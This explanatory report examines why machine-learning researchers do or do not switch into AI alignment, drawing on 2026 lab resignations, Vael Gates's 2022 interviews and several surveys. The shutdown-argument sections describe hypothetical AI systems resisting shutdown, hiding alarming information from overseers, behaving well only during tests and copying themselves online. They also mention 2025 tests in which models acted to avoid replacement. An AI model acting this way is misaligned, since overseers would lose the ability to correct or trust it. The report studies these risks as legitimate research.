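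Mint reports that he took his concerns to his managers and considered a safety role, but decided that even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) instead says he had already moved to safety research a week before he resigned. In October he testified at a New York City Council hearing that nobody knows how to stop AI models from developing goals of their own, according to News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). In November he spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. He planned to work for a non-profit organization. The agency's English report says he would do safety research there, while its French report, carried in Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), says foresight research.

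Coxon told the agency that he would ideally like to do safety research, but that there was not enough time for it and only political action would slow the companies down. He thought AI might be out of control by the end of 2027. A shorter timeline moved Bengio towards alignment research, but Coxon's was so short that it seems to have moved him away from it. Krueger also chose advocacy, but because he doubted the technical methods.

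### Where the people who left went

Two other people left frontier labs in 2026 and gave similar reasons. Robert O'Callahan, a senior software engineer, resigned from Google soon after Coxon left Anthropic. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes him as saying that his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and that AI was already progressing too fast. He announced no new job. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February and left to study poetry. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that he wrote about repeated pressure to set aside what matters most.

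| Person | Work before leaving in 2026 | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining | Advocacy; plans to join a non-profit |
| Robert O'Callahan | Engineering for AI chips | No destination announced |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards research | Poetry |

None of the three is known to have gone into alignment research, unless one counts the week that Free Press Journal describes. Only Coxon and O'Callahan were leaving capabilities work, and O'Callahan was more an engineer than an ML researcher. NDTV also lists four people who left OpenAI in 2024: Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. All four already worked on safety or alignment, so they were not switching into the field. The July list places Leike and Saunders at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo later published forecasts of how AI may develop.

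The count is small, certainly incomplete, and biased against finding switches, because a pretraining researcher who moves to the same lab's alignment team has no reason to post a resignation. If Coxon had taken the safety role and stayed, hardly anyone outside Anthropic would know his name. Public resignations come mostly from people who have given up on the lab, and those people are less likely than others to want its alignment jobs. Zero out of two is therefore almost no evidence of how often discomfort leads to a switch. The July list would make a better starting point, because someone could check in two years which of the 867 people on it had changed subject.

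### Is capabilities work harmful enough to leave?

The argument for leaving is that frontier labs are making AI more capable, much more capable AI could escape human control, and nobody yet knows how to prevent that. On this view, people who speed up capabilities leave less time to find a solution, so they should stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

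Hubinger accepts nearly all of the argument but stays. It does not apply to him directly because he already works on alignment, but colleagues who train the models have defended their own position in several ways.

A common justification for building stronger systems is Hinton's "normal excuse", that somebody else would do the work anyway. Its strength depends on who the replacement is and where she comes from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher who does 100 units of capabilities work a year resigns, and her lab replaces her with someone from a rival who does 90. The lab loses only 10 units. If the rival then fills its vacancy with someone from outside the field who does 60, the two labs together produce 150 units, down from 190. The industry loses 40 units, which is four times the first lab's loss but less than half of the departing researcher's output.

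Automation makes researchers who resign easier to replace. Joseph wrote that models do more of his pretraining team's work every month, so a lab could make up for part of a resignation with computing power. But the argument that someone else would do the work anyway fails if many people leave at once, because replacements would run out. The same argument weakens the case for some moves into alignment. If a lab would have filled an alignment post anyway, the researcher who takes it adds only the difference between her work and the next candidate's. Nor does the argument answer Coxon's reason for leaving, which was that he could not be part of the work any more. A person can refuse to do something harmful without believing that the refusal will prevent it.

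Another defence is that concerned insiders can influence what a lab does. The July letter offers some support, because its signatories included people who run research at several labs and two of the companies endorsed it. But the signatories asked for action by the government, and Altman's company had helped with the wording, so the letter is not evidence that employees can get a lab to do something its leaders oppose. Coxon had raised his concerns inside Anthropic and left anyway. In public he reached 100 million people, and lawmakers invited him to testify, largely because he had been an insider. A person can probably use that kind of influence only once. Insiders may also have prevented things that letters and resignations would not reveal. Even so, influence is a reason to stay at the company, but not on the pretraining team unless a person's influence comes from being senior there.

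Researchers also say that alignment work needs strong models, as Duvenaud's sabotage tests did. This is a good reason for alignment researchers to work where the strong models are, but it does not follow that anyone should make models stronger faster. One commentator whom thezvi quoted used to think that slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents now speed up the best alignment researchers. If he is right, strong models make extra time more valuable. Zachary Kenton, who works on human oversight of AI at Google, said in his comment on the letter that oversight was a tractable problem but needed more research and time.

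A researcher who accepts the harm argument and also thinks that alignment needs strong models will probably look for an alignment job inside a frontier lab, the kind of job Coxon considered complicit. The charge has some basis, since alignment work such as training on human feedback also helped turn language models into products. After the summer's break-outs, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations until they had added safeguards. Unsolved safety problems therefore slow a lab a little, and a person who solves them may let it speed up again. But both companies kept building models in the meantime, and a lab without alignment researchers might release the same models with more faults.

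## Interviews with 97 researchers: which risk arguments persuade

Unlike people who sign open letters or resign, many ML researchers have never had to take a position on AI risk. The best record of how they respond to the arguments comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Duvenaud was one of them and was already worried, but more than half of the others had never heard of AI alignment.

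### How Gates chose and questioned the researchers

Gates emailed people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading ML conferences. Of the 97 interviewees, 92 came from this group and five through recommendations. *Interviews*, the study's home page, describes the 92 as randomly selected, but only the invitations were random. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, which would mean more than 1,800 invitations. Gates thought the low rate favoured friendly, sociable people who had time, liked to help or wanted the payment. The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI in general but not AI safety, so people who already feared losing control of AI had no special reason to accept.

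About two thirds of the 97 researchers worked only at universities, 38 were doctoral students, 87 were men, and the median age was about 30. In *Risks from Advanced AI June 2022*, a talk at Stanford, Gates (2022) added that Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way. Several researchers brought up the war, which may have made them more willing to think about disasters, or more likely to rank AI below other dangers.

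Each Zoom interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked what excited and worried the researcher about AI, what the world might look like in 50 years, and when human-level AI would arrive, if ever. Gates then presented two arguments for concern and asked what the researcher thought of each. Gates often argued back when researchers objected, so the interviews are a better test of how they respond to the arguments in conversation than of what they believed beforehand.

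Gates's collaborator Sam Huang tagged recurring answers in the transcripts, such as the view that misuse is a bigger problem. Gates helped and made occasional corrections. Maheen Shermohammed then led the statistical analysis of the tags.

The team named two large weaknesses in this method. Gates did not ask everyone every question, because some were added late and Gates skipped others when a researcher seemed uninterested or frustrated. The team also called the tagging "somewhat haphazard". Huang did not tag blind, and Gates did not check all the tags. These weaknesses matter less for the two main arguments, which nearly everyone discussed, than for questions that only half the sample answered.

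### The wrong-goal argument and the shutdown argument

According to the wrong-goal argument, highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. Gates illustrated it in the talk with the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted an AI system to learn to win the race, but they rewarded it for points. The boat circled in one corner of the course, collecting bonus items each time they reappeared, and never finished because this earned more points than racing.

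In the interviews, Gates described a hypothetical AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximize profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Nobody knows how to turn all of that into a mathematical objective, so the system would pursue whatever objective the engineers managed to write down. An incomplete objective does little harm in a game, because the designers can see the boat going in circles, change the reward and train the system again.

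The shutdown argument gives a reason to think that this remedy could fail. A highly intelligent system will have an incentive to avoid being switched off, because it can hardly achieve any goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. In Gates's example, an AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would alarm them. It hides the information because doing so helps it make a profit, not because an engineer gave it a wish to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls aims like avoiding shutdown instrumental, and includes acquiring resources and self-improvement among them.

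The two arguments are much more worrying together than apart. People can fix a system with the wrong goal by trial and error if it lets them correct it, and a system's resistance to correction may not matter much if its goal is exactly right. A system with a wrong goal that also resists correction might leave its designers only one chance to get the goal right. In the talk, Gates went further and described how such a system could earn money online, buy computing power and perhaps cause a pandemic, without any malice towards people. The interview questions did not go that far, so a researcher who accepted both arguments had agreed that such systems would be dangerous, but not necessarily that they could cause human extinction.

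### What the researchers answered

Of the 95 researchers who responded to the wrong-goal argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 40 never did. For the shutdown argument, the figures were 55 and 36. Many of the researchers counted as accepting an argument also called it invalid at some point.

| | Wrong-goal argument | Shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
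| Never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Gave both answers (at least) | 18 | 15 |
| No response | 2 | 6 |

If we instead counted everyone who ever called an argument invalid as rejecting it, acceptance of the wrong-goal argument would fall from 58% to at most 39%, and acceptance of the shutdown argument from 60% to at most 44%. Researchers therefore disagreed with each other, and many gave both answers themselves. The totals don't show which answer they gave first, so we can't tell how many came to accept an argument after Gates replied to their objections and how many agreed at first and then thought of a problem.

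Gates told the Stanford audience that researchers had been much less willing to accept the shutdown argument than the wrong-goal argument, but the final counts show no such gap. The tags may be too crude to capture how strongly people objected, or Gates may have remembered the sharpest exchanges best. When Gates asked the audience for their views, almost everyone who typed an answer accepted the shutdown argument. The interviewees had answered an email that didn't mention the subject, and people who attend a talk on it are evidently easier to convince.

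Of the 55 researchers who called the wrong-goal argument valid, 30 had not heard of AI alignment before. Just over half of the people new to the term accepted the argument, compared with a little over 60% of those who knew it. A stranger can therefore get many ML researchers to agree within an hour that the argument is valid, and having heard of alignment before makes them only a little more likely to agree.

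### Objections and replies

The most common objection to the wrong-goal argument was that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, although answers with this tag varied widely. Gates found the objection puzzling. Companies may well get better at making systems follow instructions, but Gates doubted that commercial incentives would lead them to align very powerful systems fully with human values.

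Other researchers pointed out that people have conflicting goals too, and society copes. Gates replied that most people have little power, whereas an advanced AI system might have a lot. People also share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI system's values could be far stranger than any human's. Some researchers thought perfect alignment was unnecessary. Others expected designers to choose better objectives, or to test their systems and add safeguards before release.

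Testing will gradually expose an AI system's faults if the system does not care whether people correct it. But a system that wants to avoid correction has a reason to behave well during the test and badly afterwards, so a researcher who raises testing as an objection needs a separate reason to reject the shutdown argument.

The researchers who rejected the shutdown argument mostly said designers would not give a system an objective that led to such behaviour, or that people or other AI systems would watch over it. Some said people could physically stop it, or could avoid telling it that it can be switched off. Gates answered that a system that reasons better than its overseers might deceive them, copy itself over the internet before they reached the switch, and work out for itself that machines can be turned off.

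Gates had more sympathy for researchers who thought it was too early to say how such systems would fail. Someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made progress, because she would have known nothing about deep learning. Gates thought it would make sense to wait if human-level AI were 300 years away. Bengio gave much the same reason for not working on safety before 2023.

Gates also conceded that no AI system in 2022 tried to avoid being shut down, so a researcher who trusted only experiments had good reason to remain unconvinced. That reason is weaker now, because by 2025 Bengio could cite tests in which models acted to avoid being replaced. Researchers deliberately set up those situations, so the tests do not show how often models would act this way in ordinary use, but they do give the shutdown argument some experimental support.

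Some researchers accepted that AI could be dangerous but thought other problems were more urgent. Seventeen said they worried more about people misusing AI, and eleven said humanity faced more dangerous large-scale risks, including nuclear war. The mention of nuclear war is unsurprising, since the interviews took place in the weeks around Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Either view can lead a researcher to do useful work outside alignment.

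### Belief in human-level AI

According to *Interviews*, 75% of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build the kind of AI Gates described, which could replace people in all current jobs, including those of a chief executive or a scientist. About a third of this group expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years, and 18% in more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range. These shares add up to more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer. Only 23 of the 97 researchers ever suggested it could come within 50 years.

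Another 22% thought it would never happen, most often because they didn't see how progress so far would lead to it. Others believed that human creativity or biology was special, that an AI system would need a body, or that scientists would first have to understand the brain. Gates often replied that human intelligence had evolved without anyone understanding the brain, and that engineers are usually more efficient than evolution.

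The researchers' beliefs about when human-level AI would come were not always firm. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates reported that 30 people said at some point that it would never come, and that nine of them also estimated when it might. Four said more than 200 years, three 50 to 200 years, and two less than 50 years. Gates checked four of the nine transcripts, and in each the person said "never" before giving an estimate.

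Researchers who expected human-level AI were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments for AI risk. The Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two rankings have no connection, was 0.28 for the wrong-goal argument and 0.27 for the shutdown argument. Gates concluded that believing human-level AI will come is "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about AI risk, which is plausible because few people worry about a machine they think nobody can build. But the correlations support a weaker claim. If the belief were a true prerequisite, nobody who answered "never" would have accepted either argument, whereas these people were only less likely to accept them.

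A researcher can agree with every step of both arguments and still see nothing to worry about, because they concern only what highly intelligent systems would do if people built them. Whether she expects human-level AI probably matters more for what she does next. None of the people who said it would never come showed interest in alignment research, although Gates asked only around five of them about it. Expecting human-level AI is not sufficient either, since many who expected it rejected at least one of the arguments.

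### University rank and other predictors

Researchers at highly ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. Among the 67 people with data, acceptance had a correlation of −0.37 with university rank, which is negative because the best university has the lowest number. If there were no real connection, a correlation at least this strong would occur in about two of every thousand samples (p = 0.002). Belief that human-level AI will come had a weaker correlation with university rank (−0.27, p = 0.02).

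Gates noted that these p-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons, and the correction would matter a great deal. Judging by the numbering of the published results, the analysis appears to have compared 31 characteristics of the researchers with 12 of their answers, or 372 pairs. If none of the characteristics were connected with the answers, about 19 pairs would still fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance. The analysis found 17. The link with university rank had the lowest p-value, but among 372 pairs chance would produce one that low about half the time. When the team classified the researchers' subfields in another way, 26 pairs passed the threshold, compared with 18 expected by chance, which is only slightly stronger evidence.

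University rank may still have a real effect. Researchers who accepted the arguments also had higher h-indices, which measure how many widely cited papers a person has written. Gates described this as more sympathy for the risk arguments among "top researchers". Another explanation is that alignment researchers were already working at Berkeley, Stanford and New York University, so people in strong departments had more chances to meet them. A sample of 67 people provides little evidence for either explanation.

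More than half of the 19 computer vision researchers rejected the wrong-goal argument, compared with 18% of the 17 researchers in short-term safety and related areas such as privacy and fairness. These groups were small, and the subfields most sceptical of one argument were not reliably the most sceptical of the other. Gates called the subfield results chaotic and did not trust most of them.

### Changed beliefs and new actions

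In late July 2022, between five and six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers. Gates did not need to contact the other eleven because they had agreed before their interviews to the publication of anonymous transcripts. Gates reported that 82 replied, even though fewer than one in twenty had answered the first invitation. Of the 82, 42 (51%) said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said that it had caused them to take a new action at work.

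Researchers could report a "lasting effect" without having become convinced. Those who had accepted the wrong-goal argument reported one less often (45%) than the rest (about 60%). During the interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and the 24 who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later. But changing one's mind had almost no correlation with accepting the wrong-goal argument (0.01) or with interest in alignment work (0.04). Some researchers may have revised their timelines, or come to respect a subject they had dismissed as science fiction while still thinking its arguments were mistaken.

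The 12 who took a new action are harder to explain. When Gates asked whether they would be interested in alignment research, seven had said no and the other five had not answered. Of the 13 people who had expressed interest, 11 answered the follow-up question about new actions, and all 11 said they had taken none. If they had acted at the same rate as the people who had said no, about three of them would have done something new, and the chance of none doing so would be about 4%. Gates's team tested many such relationships, so this could easily be a fluke. Still, the result gives no reason to treat an expression of interest as a sign that someone will act.

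Expressing interest did not commit the researchers to anything. It was polite, since each was talking to a friendly stranger who was paying for the conversation and plainly cared about the answer. Most of those who said yes also attached conditions that an hour's conversation could not meet.

Gates suspected that researchers took the question to mean whether they had enough freedom to start an alignment project close to their existing work, based on whatever they understood alignment to be. Someone could truthfully say no to that and later raise the subject with a colleague or choose a slightly different project. The follow-up did not require people to describe their new actions, so some of the 12 may have done something quite small. Almost none of the 12 had heard of AI alignment before the interview, and 9 had accepted the wrong-goal argument. The arguments may therefore prompt modest changes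 among people who are new to them, but these results do not show who is likely to switch to alignment research.

Another weakness of the follow-up is that it came from the interviewer, so some people may have said the conversation mattered to be kind. Gates had no comparison group, such as researchers who had spent an hour discussing some other aspect of AI. Five months is also a short time in a research career, and a doctoral student with two unfinished papers could hardly change subject that quickly, even if the interview had persuaded her. Duvenaud joined Anthropic 16 months after his interview, and he had accepted the arguments long before it.

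### Eight texts for ML researchers

Gates also helped run a small pilot study of introductions to AI safety. About 28 randomly chosen researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, a third large ML conference, went through eight introductions, some of them recorded talks. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The readers liked "More is Different for AI", a series of posts by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt, best. Gates's Stanford talk and Bowman's essay on why language researchers should engage with AI safety came next, followed by Schulman's "Frequent arguments about alignment" and a short piece by Russell. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment work ranked sixth. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning ranked lower, and a talk on existential risk by the philosopher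 Joe Carlsmith ranked last.

The researchers preferred technical texts by and for ML researchers. In their comments they asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Texts by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were popular among people who already worried about AI, so field-builders who chose the texts that had persuaded them were probably choosing badly for this audience.

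One reader of the results objected that the most popular texts might be the ones that said least about catastrophe. The texts by Cotra and Carlsmith were perhaps the most direct about extinction, and they ranked last. A gentle introduction might persuade more people, but it might also lead them to work on problems that have little to do with the danger. The pilot could not settle this, because nobody measured whether the texts changed anyone's view of existential risk.

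Gates's talk doesn't fit this objection well, because it ranked near the top even though it explains plainly how an AI system might come to kill everyone. Its success suggests that ML researchers will listen to talk of extinction if the speaker begins with recent models and familiar failures like the boat race. But Gates was judging their own work against seven others, and the talk differed from Carlsmith's in speaker, style and examples as well as in how directly it dealt with catastrophe. Eight texts are too few to separate these influences. All the participants also read the texts in the same prescribed order, so the first ones may have affected how they received the rest.

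### After ChatGPT

The interviews, the follow-up and all eight texts in the reading pilot predate ChatGPT. To help people imagine human-level AI, Gates had to remind them that GPT-3 could write a little code and do some mathematics. Fewer researchers would now say they can't see human-level AI coming from current progress, so the 22% who answered "never" are probably a poor guide to opinion in 2026. The objections about testing and human oversight depend less on the state of the technology, so they may have changed less.

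Nobody appears to have repeated the interviews with a new sample of ML researchers in 2025 or 2026. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a 2024 set of 17 interviews, resembles Gates's project, but its interviewees were AI safety experts, who already took the risk seriously. The respondents to Field's 2025 questionnaire were more like Gates's interviewees, but nobody argued with the respondents or contacted them months later to ask what they had done.

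Interviewing the same 97 people again would be more valuable than interviewing a new sample. Gates recorded their views before ChatGPT, including whether they accepted the arguments, when few of them planned to move into alignment. Some have presumably switched since then and most have not. Comparing the two groups' 2022 answers would avoid relying on people's memories and show whether those who found the arguments convincing were the ones who later switched. But probably few of the 97 have switched, so only a large difference would be visible.

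## Questionnaires: how common the worry is among researchers

Gates's interviews show how researchers respond when someone argues with them for an hour. Questionnaires reach many more people and use the same wording for everyone, so they better show how many researchers hold the beliefs that switchers cite. But the answers depend heavily on that wording, because nobody is there to explain a question.

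### Support for more safety research

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of these, 68% thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it did, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey.

The definition of safety research changed between the surveys. In 2016 it meant research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and the examples included long-term existential risks. After consulting ML researchers who worked on safety, Zhang and colleagues redefined it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and more obedient to their operators' intentions. Under this definition, an engineer who only wanted image recognition to work in fog could support safety research. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that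 the new definition might explain some of the rise.

AI Impacts, the organization behind the 2016 survey, ran it again in 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those in the earlier rounds. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers that December but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research. If AI Impacts kept its original definition of safety, the rise from 47% to 72% reflects more than a change of wording.

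The increase may still not reflect many changed minds, because each round surveyed a new sample. The 2016 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, while the 2024 respondents came from six conferences and journals. The field also grew quickly, and newcomers may have arrived already concerned about safety. A rising percentage doesn't show how much is due to them and how much to people like Bengio, who worked in ML for decades before changing his mind.

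The people who answered also differ from those who did not. AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about a tenth, and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks researchers at frontier labs are underrepresented because their companies now publish less in the venues it sampled. In 2019, too, people who didn't respond were more likely to work in industry, and their work was cited more. The surveys are therefore least reliable for the researchers who have the most reason to feel responsible for powerful AI.

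### Estimates of extinction, and of when

The most quoted question in the AI Impacts surveys is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

In 2023 the median answer was 5%, and some very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Many headlines said that "researchers think there is a 5% chance" of extinction, which leaves out nearly all of this disagreement.

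By December 2024 the median had risen from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that far. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If 30 of those had answered 5%, the median would have been below 10%. The share who put the chance at 25% or higher, which was 26%, is more informative.

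Their timelines also became shorter. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out, so many other researchers probably revised their timelines then, as Bengio did. Yet when AI Impacts asked in 2024 when all occupations could be automated, the answer was 2098. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so many respondents can't have had a settled timeline.

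Researchers' concern about risk did not lead them to agree on what to do. Asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll in which almost 40% of 103 researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems in October 2026, after the summer's incidents. With so few respondents, the figure could easily be ten points off by chance, so it doesn't show that support for slowing down has grown.

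### Does knowing the arguments go with concern?

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), but far fewer knew the vocabulary of alignment research. One example is "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the shutdown argument, that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself. The abstract says only 21% had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

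People can also accept the idea without knowing its name. Among respondents, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field concluded that the people least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned, which is true for some questions. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But knowledge of instrumental convergence was almost uncorrelated with agreeing that researchers should be concerned (0.09).

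Even the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers who made up roughly a tenth of the sample, since they knew the terms and firmly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. Most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also attended. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

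Field tested whether reading could change people's minds by randomly assigning each respondent one of four texts and asking for their views on the same nine statements before and after. Three were warnings: Russell on alignment, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A Wired article on misuse served as the comparison. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a modest effect. The result doesn't contradict Gates's, since a few minutes' reading is much less than an hour's conversation, and Gates asked people whether their beliefs had changed rather than measuring the change.

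### How 77% and 3% can both be true

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found much less sign of concern about catastrophe. In June and July 2024 they surveyed 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online, and compared the answers with existing surveys of the British public. They asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. More common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). When choosing from a list, researchers and the public agreed that the three main harms were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

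Someone can agree with Field's statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe without thinking it likely, worrying about it much herself, or ranking it above other concerns, so she may answer this question differently. For example, if 77 of 100 researchers thought catastrophe deserved attention, but 74 of those worried more about propaganda, fraud or unemployment, only three would name catastrophe as their greatest worry.

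AI Impacts' 2024 survey fits this explanation, because respondents rated each worry separately. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% had the same level of concern about a powerful AI with the wrong goals, which is the problem that alignment researchers study.

The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues divided their categories. They coded "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. If all of these count as related worries, adding them to the 3% gives at most 12%, still a small minority. The true share may be lower because one answer could have up to three codes. One respondent under "malicious use" wrote of being worried not about a rogue superintelligence but about people using much stupider AI for their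 own benefit.

The two surveys also sampled different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, while most people on Field's mailing list had written ML papers for NeurIPS. Field's respondents also knew they were answering a survey about AI safety. These differences probably account for some of the gap, but the questions would give very different percentages even if the same people answered both.

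| Survey | Date of answers | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Published 2025 | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| AI Impacts, as Portfolio reports | December 2024 | They want more or much more safety research | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Autumn 2019 | Safety should have a higher priority | 68% |
| AI Impacts, as Portfolio reports | December 2024 | The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10% | 51% |
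| AI Impacts, as Portfolio reports | December 2024 | They have substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with the wrong goals | 46% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | Existential risk is the one thing that worries them most | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and for hiding the researchers' uncertainty behind a probability. The criticism is fair if the surveys are used to predict whether a catastrophe will happen. But O'Donovan's own question also loses information. If someone sees a 20% chance of extinction but worries most about her job, it counts her as worried only about jobs.

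The 3% could be more useful than the 77% for predicting who might switch, since people are more likely to change subject over their greatest worry than over one of many things they think deserve attention. About half of the respondents (51%) thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for human-level AI, was inevitable. About 5% of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. As in Gates's interviews, people who expect such AI are more likely to worry about it, but most of them worry more about something else.

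### The people already in alignment

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 alignment researchers to a questionnaire by the technology company AE Studio. Most respondents were under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and about 55% called themselves politically progressive.

The respondents scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotion), openness to new ideas, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. They valued compassion highly and tradition very little. More than 70% were extremely willing, in a test, to wait for a larger reward instead of taking a smaller one now. Fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk.

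These traits may help explain why some people take a distant danger seriously, and Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion helps draw people to AI safety. But their comparison group was the general population. Other ML researchers may also be unusually open, conscientious and patient. If so, these traits would not explain why only some of them moved into alignment. Working on possible catastrophes may also make people more anxious.

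The respondents generally disagreed that capabilities and alignment research are mutually exclusive, and that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. They expected the rest of the community to see more of a conflict than it did. Still, more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Berg and colleagues think respondents saw capabilities research as moving so fast that alignment work would add little to its speed, but they did not ask respondents for their reasons.

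Someone who sees the two as compatible can move into alignment without condemning her old work or giving up her skills. But she also has less reason to move if she thinks her present work can help with alignment. The survey can't show which effect is stronger, because all its respondents were already in the field.

Berg and colleagues recruited almost all of the respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible person. A researcher who moved into alignment through a university department and never read LessWrong would probably have missed the post. The survey dates from spring 2024, when most respondents did not expect AGI within five years. About 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, so most had arrived since 2022. They may have switched from other ML work or started their careers in alignment.

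### From belief to work

In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents wanted safety to have a higher priority. Even with a broad definition of safety, only 15% called themselves very familiar with it, which the questionnaire explained as having worked on the topic. Researchers can want the field to do more on safety without intending to work on it themselves. The next section looks at why people who accept the arguments don't move into alignment research.

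Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers would do if their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. This question comes closer to a career decision than the questions about AI risk do, but it was hypothetical, and respondents did not have to act on their answers.

As the invented example of 1,000 researchers showed, explaining why people switch requires a record of what they believed before they moved. A questionnaire would have to go to the same people at least twice, two or three years apart, and ask about their main subject and motives as well as their beliefs. The survey team could first ask everyone what might make them change subject, and later ask those who moved why they did and those who stayed why they didn't. Comparing the answers would show whether people's accounts of their reasons changed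 after they moved.

Such a survey would have to be large. If 1% of ML researchers switched to alignment each year, and AI Impacts wrote to its 1,580 respondents again after three years and got replies from 60%, it would find about 28 switchers. It could find more by checking the papers of those who didn't reply, since a switch changes what a person publishes on.

No published study appears to combine repeated questions about belief, a record of each person's main subject and a question about motive. Some studies include some of these elements. Zhang and colleagues included people who had taken the 2016 survey, but compared the two years' totals on safety without reporting whether individuals had changed their minds, and recommended panel studies. Field asked people twice, but within a single session. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study that consulted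 272 experts about the risks themselves in three rounds in late 2025. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a standing panel whose members make forecasts about AI, not about their careers.

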